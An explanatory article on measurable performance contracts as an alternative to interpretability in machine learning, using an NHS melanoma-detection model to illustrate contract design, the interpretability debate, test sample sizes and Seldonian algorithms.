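# Measurable Performance Contracts as an Alternative to Interpretability in Machine Learning

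## What is a performance contract for a machine-learning system?

A performance contract for a machine-learning system is a stated requirement for how the system must behave. It consists of measures, the conditions under which they apply, and a rule for deciding whether the system passes. For example, a hospital buying a model to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions might require by contract that the model miss at most 5% of melanomas, and that this be shown with 95% confidence. Anyone who can run the model on enough photographs with known diagnoses can check whether it meets this requirement without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Some researchers and regulators therefore see performance contracts as an alternative to requiring interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs.

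### Trained models and the difficulty of reading them

A machine-learning model is a function that turns input data into output data. Its developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers (parameters) rather than writing out the rule it follows. A training procedure then changes these numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples (the training data). DERM, a tool that the London company Skin Analytics supplies to hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), is one such model. It takes a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and returns a suggested diagnosis, e.g., melanoma or benign, and a recommendation on whether to refer the patient.

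Many such models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. Engineers can inspect every number in the network, but that alone does not show why it classifies one mole as suspicious and another as not. For years many researchers believed that single neurons mixed unrelated concepts. Their most famous example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

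That belief is now in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its standard examples and that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Neural networks may be more readable than most people assumed, but understanding individual neurons does not yet fully explain why a model flagged a particular lesion.

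People also mean different things when they ask for such an account. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model itself works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that standard, a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces afterward, such as a heat map of influential pixels or a set of similar past cases. Such an explanation may help a doctor but may not match what the model computed.

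Performance contracts rely on black-box testing, which means running the model and measuring its outputs. Developers usually keep some examples with known answers out of training and test the model on these held-out data, because a model could score well on its training examples by memorising the answers. As Lipton notes, most common metrics need only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so a tester can calculate them whatever the model's design. For melanoma, the correct answer comes from histology, a pathologist's examination of the removed tissue.

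### The three parts of a contract

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gave the idea a formal definition, as part of an argument that people can judge whether to trust a model without interpretability. A contract is a triple:

C = (P, {T₁, …, Tₙ}, S)

P is a data distribution, the population of inputs on which the model has to succeed. Each T is a task, which Shen defines as a computable function that runs the model on data and measures some property of its behaviour. S is a success function that takes the results and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The tasks can measure accuracy, fairness, privacy, computing time and other properties, but only if someone has already turned the property into a calculation.

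"Photographs of skin lesions" is too vague a description of the distribution for the hospital's contract. DERM's intended use shows how much detail is necessary. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports that DERM is intended for adults with one to three suspicious lesions, none wider than about 15 mm. That use excludes open ulcers, lesions under a nail, lesions that a doctor has already biopsied, and lesions behind hair, tattoos or scars. The hospital's contract needs a similar list, along with the type of camera and the route by which patients arrive. Together these are the operating conditions.

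The task is the miss rate, which is the fraction of melanomas in the sample that the model fails to flag. The success function compares this rate with the 5% threshold and allows for chance. At 95% confidence, a model whose true miss rate is above 5% would pass at most one time in twenty.

The wording of the success function can decide whether a system passes. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, report that an earlier version of DERM correctly labelled 133 of 140 melanomas at a Birmingham hospital trust, a sensitivity (the share of melanomas found) of 95.0%. This exactly met the company's target, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 90% to 97.6%, so the true miss rate could have been as high as one in ten. This version would have passed a contract based only on the observed rate, but it would have failed the hospital's contract. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000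 patients assessed across the UK* gives a later figure of 97% of 1,889 melanomas, a larger sample that makes the estimate much less uncertain.

A miss limit is also not enough, because a model that flags every photograph misses nothing. At the same Birmingham trust, the earlier version of DERM wrongly flagged about 41% of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma and its successor about 19%, yet both met the company's 95% target. A hospital would want a second task in the set, such as the share of harmless lesions that the model flags, with its own threshold.

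How many false alarms a buyer can accept depends on how the system's output is used. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry imagines software that searches 1,000 images for stop signs. It returns 400 images, including 190 of the 200 that contain a sign. The software therefore finds 95% of the images with signs, but more than half of the images it returns have none. If people then check the 400 images by hand, the software still saves them a good deal of work. In a self-driving car, the same proportion of false alarms would cause needless stops and probably rear-end collisions.

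Berry suggests basing the threshold on what people achieve at the same task, at least where lives depend on it. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) report one such comparison, from an NHS department in the north-west of England, in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*. The software, DERM, had a sensitivity of 95.3% for skin cancers of all kinds, against 88.5% for dermatologists. The comparison somewhat favours the software because it covers only lesions that the dermatologists found suspicious enough to send for biopsy, including those where cancer was not their leading diagnosis.

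### What a contract assumes about the world

A hospital does not ultimately want a low miss rate on photographs. It wants people with melanoma to get treatment in time. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a formula for the gap between the two. It goes back to a framework that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997, and Berry applies it to AI:

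D, S ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement, a statement about the world that the buyer wants to be true. S now stands for the specification, which describes how the system behaves at its interface with the world. D is the set of domain assumptions, which are the things the system's designers take for granted about its surroundings. The symbol ⊢ means "entail", so if the assumptions hold and the system meets its specification, the requirement follows. If an assumption is false, the requirement can fail even when the system fully meets its specification.

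In the melanoma example, R is timely treatment and S is the 5% limit on misses. D is much longer. Family doctors have to refer the right patients, staff have to photograph the right lesion with the right equipment, the test photographs have to resemble the ones that arrive later, the pathologists' diagnoses have to be correct, and a dermatologist has to act on each flag. These conditions have not always held in use. Thomas and colleagues report that audits of DERM found a small number of images that staff had taken with an unapproved device. They also describe two melanomas beneath the skin, with no change at the surface, that DERM labelled benign. Reviewers later judged that these lesions had been unsuitable for the service. On that reading, the two missed melanomas lie outside the operating conditions and would not count as a breach.

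The same output can also be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another. Earnshaw and colleagues found that DERM had labelled three cancers, one of them an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of sun-damaged skin. All three patients saw a dermatologist because this hospital referred people with that label. A hospital that gave the label low priority might have seen these patients only after a long delay.

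Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, list the assumptions that must hold for test data to count as evidence: the data represent their source accurately, the source barely changes over time, and the metrics capture what the contract is about. Shen describes a common failure in which developers of early medical models trained them on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that they would perform well at another. A buyer can estimate the miss rate directly if it has its own photographs and confirmed diagnoses, but has to infer it if it has only the vendor's results from elsewhere.

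### Four forms of contract

An error limit caps the rate of one kind of mistake over the whole distribution. The hospital's 5% limit on missed melanomas is an example.

A subgroup target sets a threshold that the model must meet separately for each named group of people. The hospital could apply its 5% limit to each of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which range from palest to darkest. *CUBICS* (2026), a framework for safety-relevant machine-learning components, similarly distinguishes one guarantee per situation from a single guarantee that averages over situations. The average is easier to report, but good results in a common situation can hide bad ones in a rare situation. Data for separate guarantees may also be missing. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, patients with the two darkest skin types had 94 lesions with a final diagnosis, but none were melanoma, so nobody could have calculated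 a miss rate for these patients.

A service-level guarantee covers performance in use and attaches a remedy. The vendor might promise that each quarter the model will flag at least 95% of the melanomas that pathologists later confirm, with a partial refund if it does not. The remedy can also be technical. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out a machine-readable contract for kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic. Each clause specifies a metric, a threshold, an allowance for exceeding it, and a response, ranging from a log entry to a switch to a fallback kernel.

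In a certification test, someone other than the seller examines the system and issues a certificate if it passes. A laboratory could keep a set of photographs that the seller has never seen, run the model on them, and certify that it met the 5% limit under the stated conditions. Certificates often depend on more than a test score. Before DERM gained certification as a Class IIa medical device in June 2022, the approved body assessed the company's quality management system and technical documentation.

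These forms can overlap. A certificate might record that a model met an error limit and several subgroup targets, and a service-level guarantee might then require the vendor to make sure the model continues to meet them.

### Where the idea comes from

The language of contracts entered this field partly through the philosophy of trust. Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that a person who trusts someone to do a task believes that she has committed to it and relies on her to do it. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, calls this kind of trust "contractual" and takes up Hawley's contrast with a bookshelf, which people rely on to hold their books without thinking it has made a commitment or blaming it when it falls. Jacovi and colleagues applied the idea to AI, arguing that all human trust in AI is trust that some contract will be kept, and that any discussion of such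 trust has to make the contract explicit.

A model, however, looks more like the shelf than like a person who has made a promise. Shen treats it as a tool without moral agency, and Jacovi and colleagues, who start from trust between people, still place the obligation on the developer. A performance contract is therefore best understood as the vendor's commitment about how the model will behave.

Software engineers had meanwhile developed their own contracts. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares software to a courier in Paris. The client supplies a package of no more than 5 kg, within set dimensions, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. In a program, the client's obligations become a precondition and the supplier's become a postcondition. If the precondition fails, the error is in the caller and the routine need not meet the postcondition; if the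 precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the error is in the routine. The operating conditions in a machine-learning contract divide responsibility in much the same way. If they exclude ulcerated lesions, a hospital that submits a photograph of one has no claim on the vendor when the model gets it wrong. Each exclusion a vendor adds therefore makes the contract easier to keep.

Meyer's postconditions have to hold on every call, and a single violation means there is a bug. A learned model usually cannot meet that standard, but it can still meet a 5% limit on missed melanomas if it misses one. Later work has adapted contracts to allow for some failures. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking systems with learned components, pairs assumptions with guarantees and calculates the probability that a run of the system satisfies the contract. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026)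 separates hard limits from soft ones for AI agents, which act through software tools. It allows an agent to breach a soft limit if the agent recovers within a bounded window.

The legal ancestor is performance-based regulation, which sets the outcome a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace the approach back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a shipbuilder to make the vessel watertight. They contrast it with design standards, which prescribe exactly how to comply. Performance standards can be loose or tight. A railway rule might require that trackside vegetation "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that it stay at least three feet from the track. The loose version is closer to what the public wants but requires the inspector's judgement, while anyone with a tape measure can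 enforce the tight one. The hospital's 5% limit is a tight standard.

To give firms this freedom, a regulator needs enough information to specify, measure and monitor performance. Coglianese and colleagues report that this is easiest when the results can be observed directly, as with continuous monitoring of smokestack emissions. For rare catastrophes such as a nuclear accident, regulators have to rely on predictions of performance, which may come from computer models that themselves need approval.

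## Why prefer tested behaviour to an understandable model?

The argument for performance contracts starts from the observation that people often have good reason to rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses these drugs to argue, in the context of medical AI, that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models, without assurance that patients gain something in return, is "a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out London's view before arguing against it.

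The Vector Institute's *Machine Learning Interpretability* paraphrases a similar example from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A patient must choose between a black-box machine surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. The choice looks easy because the 90% rate is given. In a real hospital, someone has to establish that rate for patients like this one.

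### Reliability as a ground for trust

Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They rely on a version called computational reliabilism, which *From understanding to justifying* describes in the context of forensic evidence. On this view, people have better grounds for believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm consistently gives scientifically valid results, even if it sometimes errs. The signs of reliability include metrics as well as the standards and practices followed in designing, using and maintaining the algorithm. A hospital that followed the theory would check both how many melanomas the model missed and how the vendor collected and labelled its photographs.

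Hatherley objects that an algorithm can be reliable but never trustworthy because, like the bookshelf in Hawley's example, it makes no commitments. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, which discusses how to train clinicians, responds with a less demanding definition from Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. That definition raises the practical question of how much checking a hospital can safely drop once a model has passed its tests.

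In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it undermines two goals: results that generalise and good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. A high score on past cases does not guarantee either.

### Goals in place of explanations

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that interpretability is a clear enough goal to require. People who ask for it may want to understand the prediction, how the model produced it, or the reasons that justify it. A complete causal account of a network's output does not necessarily give anyone a reason to believe the output. Pedeferri (2021), summarising Krishnan's paper, quotes a comparison with asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired.

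Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that they should consider other ways of achieving that goal. For example, a hospital might ask for an interpretable model because it fears worse results on dark skin. It could instead measure the miss rate for each skin type, provided it has enough melanoma cases from patients with dark skin. The study by Thomas and colleagues had too few. Krishnan does not regard the case for abandoning the concept of interpretability as decisive.

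Interpretability can also be measured, at least for a given task and audience, which answers the charge that it is vague. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defend interpretability but agree that researchers often rely on knowing it when they see it. They propose experiments instead. A researcher could give people an explanation and an input and test whether they can predict the model's output, or test whether doctors who receive explanations make better diagnoses.

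In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) calls the complaint about black boxes a category error, because it directs attention to the machinery when the responsibility lies with people. Someone built each system for a purpose and decided it was fit for that purpose, and others can demand the reasons for that decision. An advertising company may be unable to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows why it keeps the system, which is profitable and meets its targets for clicks.

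Kroll, however, wants more than output tests. He distinguishes extensional understanding, which comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes, from intensional understanding, which comes from a system's goals and design. Intensional understanding requires records of who set the requirements and which alternatives they rejected. One of his examples shows why output tests may not be enough. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. Kroll says reviewers should reject such a model, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and applicants could exploit the rule. But reviewers must know that the model uses clothing. They could learn this from a list of inputs if clothing were a column in a table, but not if the model worked from photographs of applicants.

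David Weinberger, a senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, applied similar reasoning to regulation in *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018). According to Quartz, Weinberger argues that machine-learning models can work well because they use more variables than people can follow, so simplifying them would defeat their purpose. He proposes that society instead decide what it wants systems to optimise. For example, regulators can decide whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety without understanding its neural network. Quartz notes that this approach suits public-facing products better than cases where people need to know what happened, such as the loss of a satellite.

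Weinberger's proposal assumes that people can set the right goals without seeing how the system reasons. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, points out that the people who set goals, those who develop criteria and those who apply the criteria to cases normally explain their reasoning to one another, and that inscrutable tools can disrupt this exchange. A dermatologist who sees why colleagues miss certain melanomas can tell the hospital that its target is wrong, which is harder to do from a miss rate alone. Strandburg nevertheless concludes that information about a tool's design, function and use can serve much of the purpose of explanation.

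### Shen's ladder and proof

Shen turns these ideas into a formal argument using four ordered levels of access to a model. The examples in the last column apply these levels to the melanoma contract.

| Level | Access | Questions a person can answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know the model exists | None | A patient who does not know that software assessed the photograph |
| 1 | Knows of the model but has limited ability to run it | What goes in, and what comes out? | A hospital using a web service with a cap on submissions |
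| 2 | Can run it at will but cannot see inside | How does it perform on any task and dataset? | A test laboratory with its own copy |
| 3 | Can run it at will and understand its internals | What has it learned, and how does it decide? | An engineer with a copy and accurate tools for reading it |

Shen defines the trustworthiness of a model on a contract as the probability that it will succeed, given the available evidence B about its behaviour:

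Pr(S = 1 | B)

S is the contract's success function, which returns 1 for a pass. The proof then takes four steps:

1. To evaluate trust is to estimate or infer this probability.
2. Success depends only on the contract's tasks, and each task is a calculation that someone performs by running the model on data.
3. A person with level 2 access can run the model on any task and any data.
4. Level 2 access is therefore sufficient to evaluate trust.

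Level 3 adds insight into the internals to what level 2 already provides. If level 2 is sufficient, interpretability is unnecessary.

The conclusion follows directly from the definitions, and the proof depends mostly on step 2, which assumes that someone can write everything the buyer cares about as a calculation on the model's behaviour. Shen admits that ethical principles can be hard to express this way but thinks people should keep trying. Anyone who believes that some requirements can never be expressed this way has no reason to accept the proof for those requirements.

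The proof also needs data. A laboratory with a copy of the melanoma model can obtain an output for any photograph, but it cannot calculate a miss rate without confirmed diagnoses for photographs from the contract's population. The argument therefore holds for the 5% limit if the hospital can collect enough photographs of confirmed melanomas from its own patients, but not for a promise about a camera that nobody has built yet. Shen acknowledges that evaluation can take enormous effort even where level 2 access is enough in principle.

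Shen's title also claims that black-box interaction is necessary for trust, but the support for this is weaker. Shen compares models with software, which engineers test as well as read, and with drugs, which regulators do not approve on theory alone. Yet Shen accepts that knowing the internals can be enough when the model and contract are simple. If a loan model is a list of three rules and its contract forbids using an applicant's postcode, a reader can check compliance without running the model.

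### Estimating success and inferring it

Whether interpretability has a role depends largely on whether the buyer can estimate the model's performance from a sample or has to infer it. If independent samples from the contract's population are abundant, developers can even train on the contract's own task and still measure performance on held-out cases with small error bars. If samples are scarce, developers can train on similar data from elsewhere and save the contract's samples for the test, but the error bars will be larger.

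When the contract is vague, or nobody can sample its cases before deployment, the buyer has to infer how the model will perform from other evidence, such as tests on different data or facts about the design. For example, a proof may show that reordering a network's inputs never changes its output, whatever the data. Developers who trained a model on rotated photographs can expect rotation to make little difference, but only for rotations like those in training.

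Interpretability can also support inferences about a model's behaviour. Shen describes an image model that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict, without collecting any photographs, that the model will often fail on sauce without a spoon. Shen considers such findings more useful for criticising a model than for defending it. One piece of bad reasoning undermines every case that depends on it, but dozens of sensible ones do not establish an error rate. Even on Shen's account, then, examining a model's internal reasoning is most valuable where tests are hardest to run.

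### Problems that nobody can fully state

Doshi-Velez and Kim base their defence of interpretability on this kind of case. They argue that the need for it comes from incompleteness in how a problem is formulated, which they distinguish from uncertainty. A hospital that tests a model on only 140 melanomas is uncertain about the miss rate, but it can calculate a confidence interval. Incompleteness means that the formulation leaves something out, and the interval does not reflect the effect of that omission.

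They give five kinds of example. A scientist wants knowledge, which cannot be defined completely enough to optimise for. A safety engineer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want fair decisions but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode, or may overlook a bias. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

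The melanoma contract could be incomplete in a similar way, because it counts every missed melanoma equally. If a dermatologist learned that the model relied heavily on a lesion's width, she might realise that it would tend to miss small melanomas, including dangerous ones, and that the hospital should have set a separate limit for them. She would not have thought of this from the overall miss rate alone.

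Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and validated it well enough in real use. Aircraft collision avoidance is one of their examples, and Shen also uses it to show that people can trust a black box. Both sides therefore accept opaque systems with a long record. They disagree about consequential systems without one, and a hospital's new model is usually such a system.

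Shen's answer to incompleteness is to work on better definitions. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that this has worked in some areas, where researchers formalised notions of fairness and privacy and rigorous work followed without interpretability. Shen concedes that a person who understands a model may see that it is unfair before being able to say which definition of fairness it violates. The remaining dispute is about what to do until better definitions exist. Definitions cannot cover a problem that nobody has thought of, but inspecting the model might reveal it. How useful inspection is for this purpose depends on how often it has found faults that tests missed, and there are documented cases.

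The case for preferring tested behaviour also depends on how much effort it takes to inspect a model, which may be falling. In 2022, Shen expected the access people need for each kind of question to change as research progressed. If Cammarata is right that people can now understand most neurons, a buyer who relies on black-box tests alone gives up more now than in 2022.

### Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

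London's charge of lethal prejudice holds only if the understandable model performs worse. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that such models must perform worse. Rudin reports that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past convictions.

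The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin found an equally accurate model with just three if-then rules about age and past crimes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter each one incorrectly 1% of the time, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A simpler model can therefore compare better with a complicated one in use than their test scores suggest.

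Understanding a model can also help its developers improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed dataset. The team made much larger gains by interpreting the results, which led them to correct the data and discard false assumptions.

Photographs are a harder case for this argument. The COMPAS result doesn't show whether an interpretable model can match a black box's accuracy on skin lesions. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, reply that choosing an interpretable model will sometimes mean accepting a less accurate one, in medicine and other fields, and that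 people should acknowledge this openly.

Under a performance contract, the hospital can test interpretable and uninterpretable models against the same limits on misses and false alarms. If an interpretable model meets them, the hospital can get a model it understands without giving up the performance it asked for. But the contract alone gives vendors no reason to offer such a model. Rudin notes that companies profit from keeping models secret and that nobody has an obvious way to charge for a model made of three rules. A buyer who values interpretability would have to ask for it separately.

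Rudin and the supporters of contracts agree that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model redundant, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases those are. Shen cites the same argument and adds that users then have to trust the explanation as well as the model. Babic and Cohen call explainable AI "fool's gold". These objections do not apply to models that people can understand directly.

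### What people do with a transparent model

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate black box may not benefit patients, because the benefit depends on how doctors and patients respond to its output. If doctors avoid a system because they cannot understand it, patients do not benefit from its accuracy. They cite interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues in which some medical practitioners wanted the most accurate system possible, while others wanted one that pointed out suspicious regions for them to judge and "doesn't have to be very accurate". The second group may accept some loss of accuracy in order to know why the system marked a region. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues more generally that a formal conflict between accuracy and interpretability in a model does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them.

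This argument needs evidence that understandable models lead to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea in four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. In the first three experiments, participants saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The model was either "clear", with each feature's weight displayed, or a black box. The researchers matched the models' predictions for nearly all the apartments, so that differences in participants' behaviour would come from the presentation.

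The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, those with a model assessed twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People with the clear two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, even though copying its predictions would have reduced their errors.

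The last two apartments were unusual. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom and priced it at $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was too high. People who saw a clear model gave estimates closer to this price than people who saw a black box. Those who saw the clear two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average.

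A second experiment, with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the original level, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people recorded their own estimates before seeing a model, and those with a clear model were no worse at noticing its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd apartments. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again did worse when they saw no warning, but the difference disappeared when they saw one.

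Shen takes findings of this kind as a sign that transparency can give people false comfort. The experiments are better evidence that transparency distracts people than that it makes them trust a model too much. People who saw the clear two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not in the second. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments in either experiment. The participants were also laypeople using linear models in short sessions, so the results may not apply to dermatologists.

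The experiments also leave out another use of transparency, inspection before release. The researchers designed the misleading apartments by looking at the models' large weight for bathrooms. An engineer who looked at the same weight could have predicted the error and fixed the model, or added the warning. Evidence against showing a model's workings to busy users is therefore little evidence against giving them to a reviewer.

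It makes sense for users to test the explanation along with the model. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI decision support in clinics, notes that some types of explanation give clinicians false confidence. Kroll proposes judging explanations by whether they help people and machine perform better together on a particular task. The hospital could have its dermatologists assess the same lesions with and without an explanation of the model's output, and apply the 5% limit to the share of melanomas that doctor and model miss when working together.

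## How is an error limit proved, and how many tests does it take?

If a model misses few melanomas in a test, a high miss rate is implausible, because a model with a high rate would probably have missed more. A finite number of photographs can't establish the exact rate, so the hospital's contract allows a small chance, written α, that a bad model passes by luck. At 95% confidence, α = 0.05.

### Passing with no misses

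The simplest test passes a model only if it misses nothing. Suppose a model misses each melanoma with probability p, independently of the others. It finds any one melanoma with probability 1 − p, and it finds n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Models further above the limit pass less often, so it is enough to control a model that sits exactly at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of cases:

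n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With α = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, so the hospital needs to test the model on 59 melanomas, and the model must flag all of them. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the formula at 95% confidence becomes roughly 3/p. Halving the permitted miss rate therefore doubles the size of the test.

Only melanomas count towards a miss rate, and most suspicious lesions are something else. If one photograph in 50 shows a melanoma, a hospital needs about 2,950 photographs on average to collect 59 melanomas. Nearly half of batches that size would contain fewer than 59, so a hospital that wants to be 95% sure of having enough should plan for about 3,600. It also needs a reliable diagnosis for the lesions that the model did not flag, because any missed melanomas are among them. Proving a separate limit for each skin type would take 59 melanomas from each.

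The test needs only 59 melanomas because it allows no misses, but this also means it fails many good models. A model with a true miss rate of 2% is well within the contract, yet it has only about a 30% chance of passing (0.98⁵⁹). A model that misses 1% fails almost half the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, the vendor would need a model that misses about one melanoma in 560.

The remedy is to allow some misses and test on more melanomas. In each row below, a model whose true miss rate is at the 5% limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

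| Misses allowed | Melanomas needed | Photographs, on average | Chance that a model missing 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 55% |
| 9 | 311 | 15,550 | 90% |

A vendor with a good model has reason to pay for a larger test, because the extra photographs mostly protect the vendor, while the hospital's protection is the same in every row of the table. With seven misses, the earlier version of DERM would have needed a test on 260 melanomas to pass, but the Birmingham test had only 140.

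The two sides must choose a row before they see any results. Suppose the vendor starts with 59 melanomas, continues to 93 if the model misses one, and to 124 if it has missed two by then. Each stage would be a valid test on its own, but together they let a model at the 5% limit pass about 9% of the time. Valid staged tests use stricter thresholds at each stage to make up for the extra chances to pass.

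A 95% confidence level means that a model which breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't give the probability that a model which passed is good, because that also depends on how many bad models vendors submit. If 100 vendors submit models that each miss 6% of melanomas, on average two or three will pass the 59-melanoma test, and every model that passes will break the limit.

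### Measures that are not simply right or wrong

The zero-failure formula works for outcomes that are either a hit or a miss. A hospital might prefer to count a missed thick melanoma as 1 and a missed thin one as 0.4, since the thick one is more dangerous. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, covers this case. For n independent values between 0 and 1, with true average μ and sample average x̄,

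Pr(μ − x̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives a margin to add to the observed average. With confidence 1 − α,

μ ≤ x̄ + √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

The inequality needs no assumption about how the values are distributed within their range, but it requires more cases as a result. If the hospital used it for the plain 5% limit and observed no misses, it would need 600 melanomas instead of 59, because the bound has to hold even for quantities that vary far more than a rare miss does. The number of cases also grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p, so the gap widens as the limit gets tighter.

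### Putting the test inside the training procedure

In the cases described so far, the vendor trains a model and someone tests it afterwards. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) proposed making the test part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

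Their complaint about ordinary training is that it gives users no practical way to set a limit. An ordinary algorithm searches for the model with the best score on some objective. A user who wants to prevent a certain behaviour can add a penalty for it, but must then choose how heavily the penalty weighs against accuracy. The right weight depends on the data, and few doctors or admissions officers could work it out. A Seldonian algorithm instead accepts a limit in the user's own units, together with a tolerated probability of breaking it:

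Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from the data. The function g measures the unwanted behaviour and is positive when the model breaks the limit. For the hospital, g would be the true miss rate minus 0.05, and δ would be 0.05. One version of the procedure works as follows:

1. The user supplies g and δ. The user does not need to know which models satisfy the limit.
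2. The algorithm divides the data into two parts.
3. It uses one part to choose a candidate. Among the models that it predicts will pass the test to come, it picks the one that scores best on the main objective, such as the fewest false alarms.
4. It runs a safety test on the other part, using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an upper bound on the unwanted behaviour.
5. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

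Dividing the data matters because a search over many models tends to find one that looks safe by luck. If a vendor checks ten models that break the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 50%. A Seldonian algorithm chooses one candidate without using the safety data, then tests it on that data once. A vendor that received "No Solution Found" and kept adjusting the model against the same safety data would lose the guarantee.

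Refusing to return a model makes sense when there is a fallback, such as a hospital's dermatologists. Such an algorithm would be harder to use where a decision is required every time. An algorithm that always refused would also satisfy the definition, so the designer has to care about the main objective as well.

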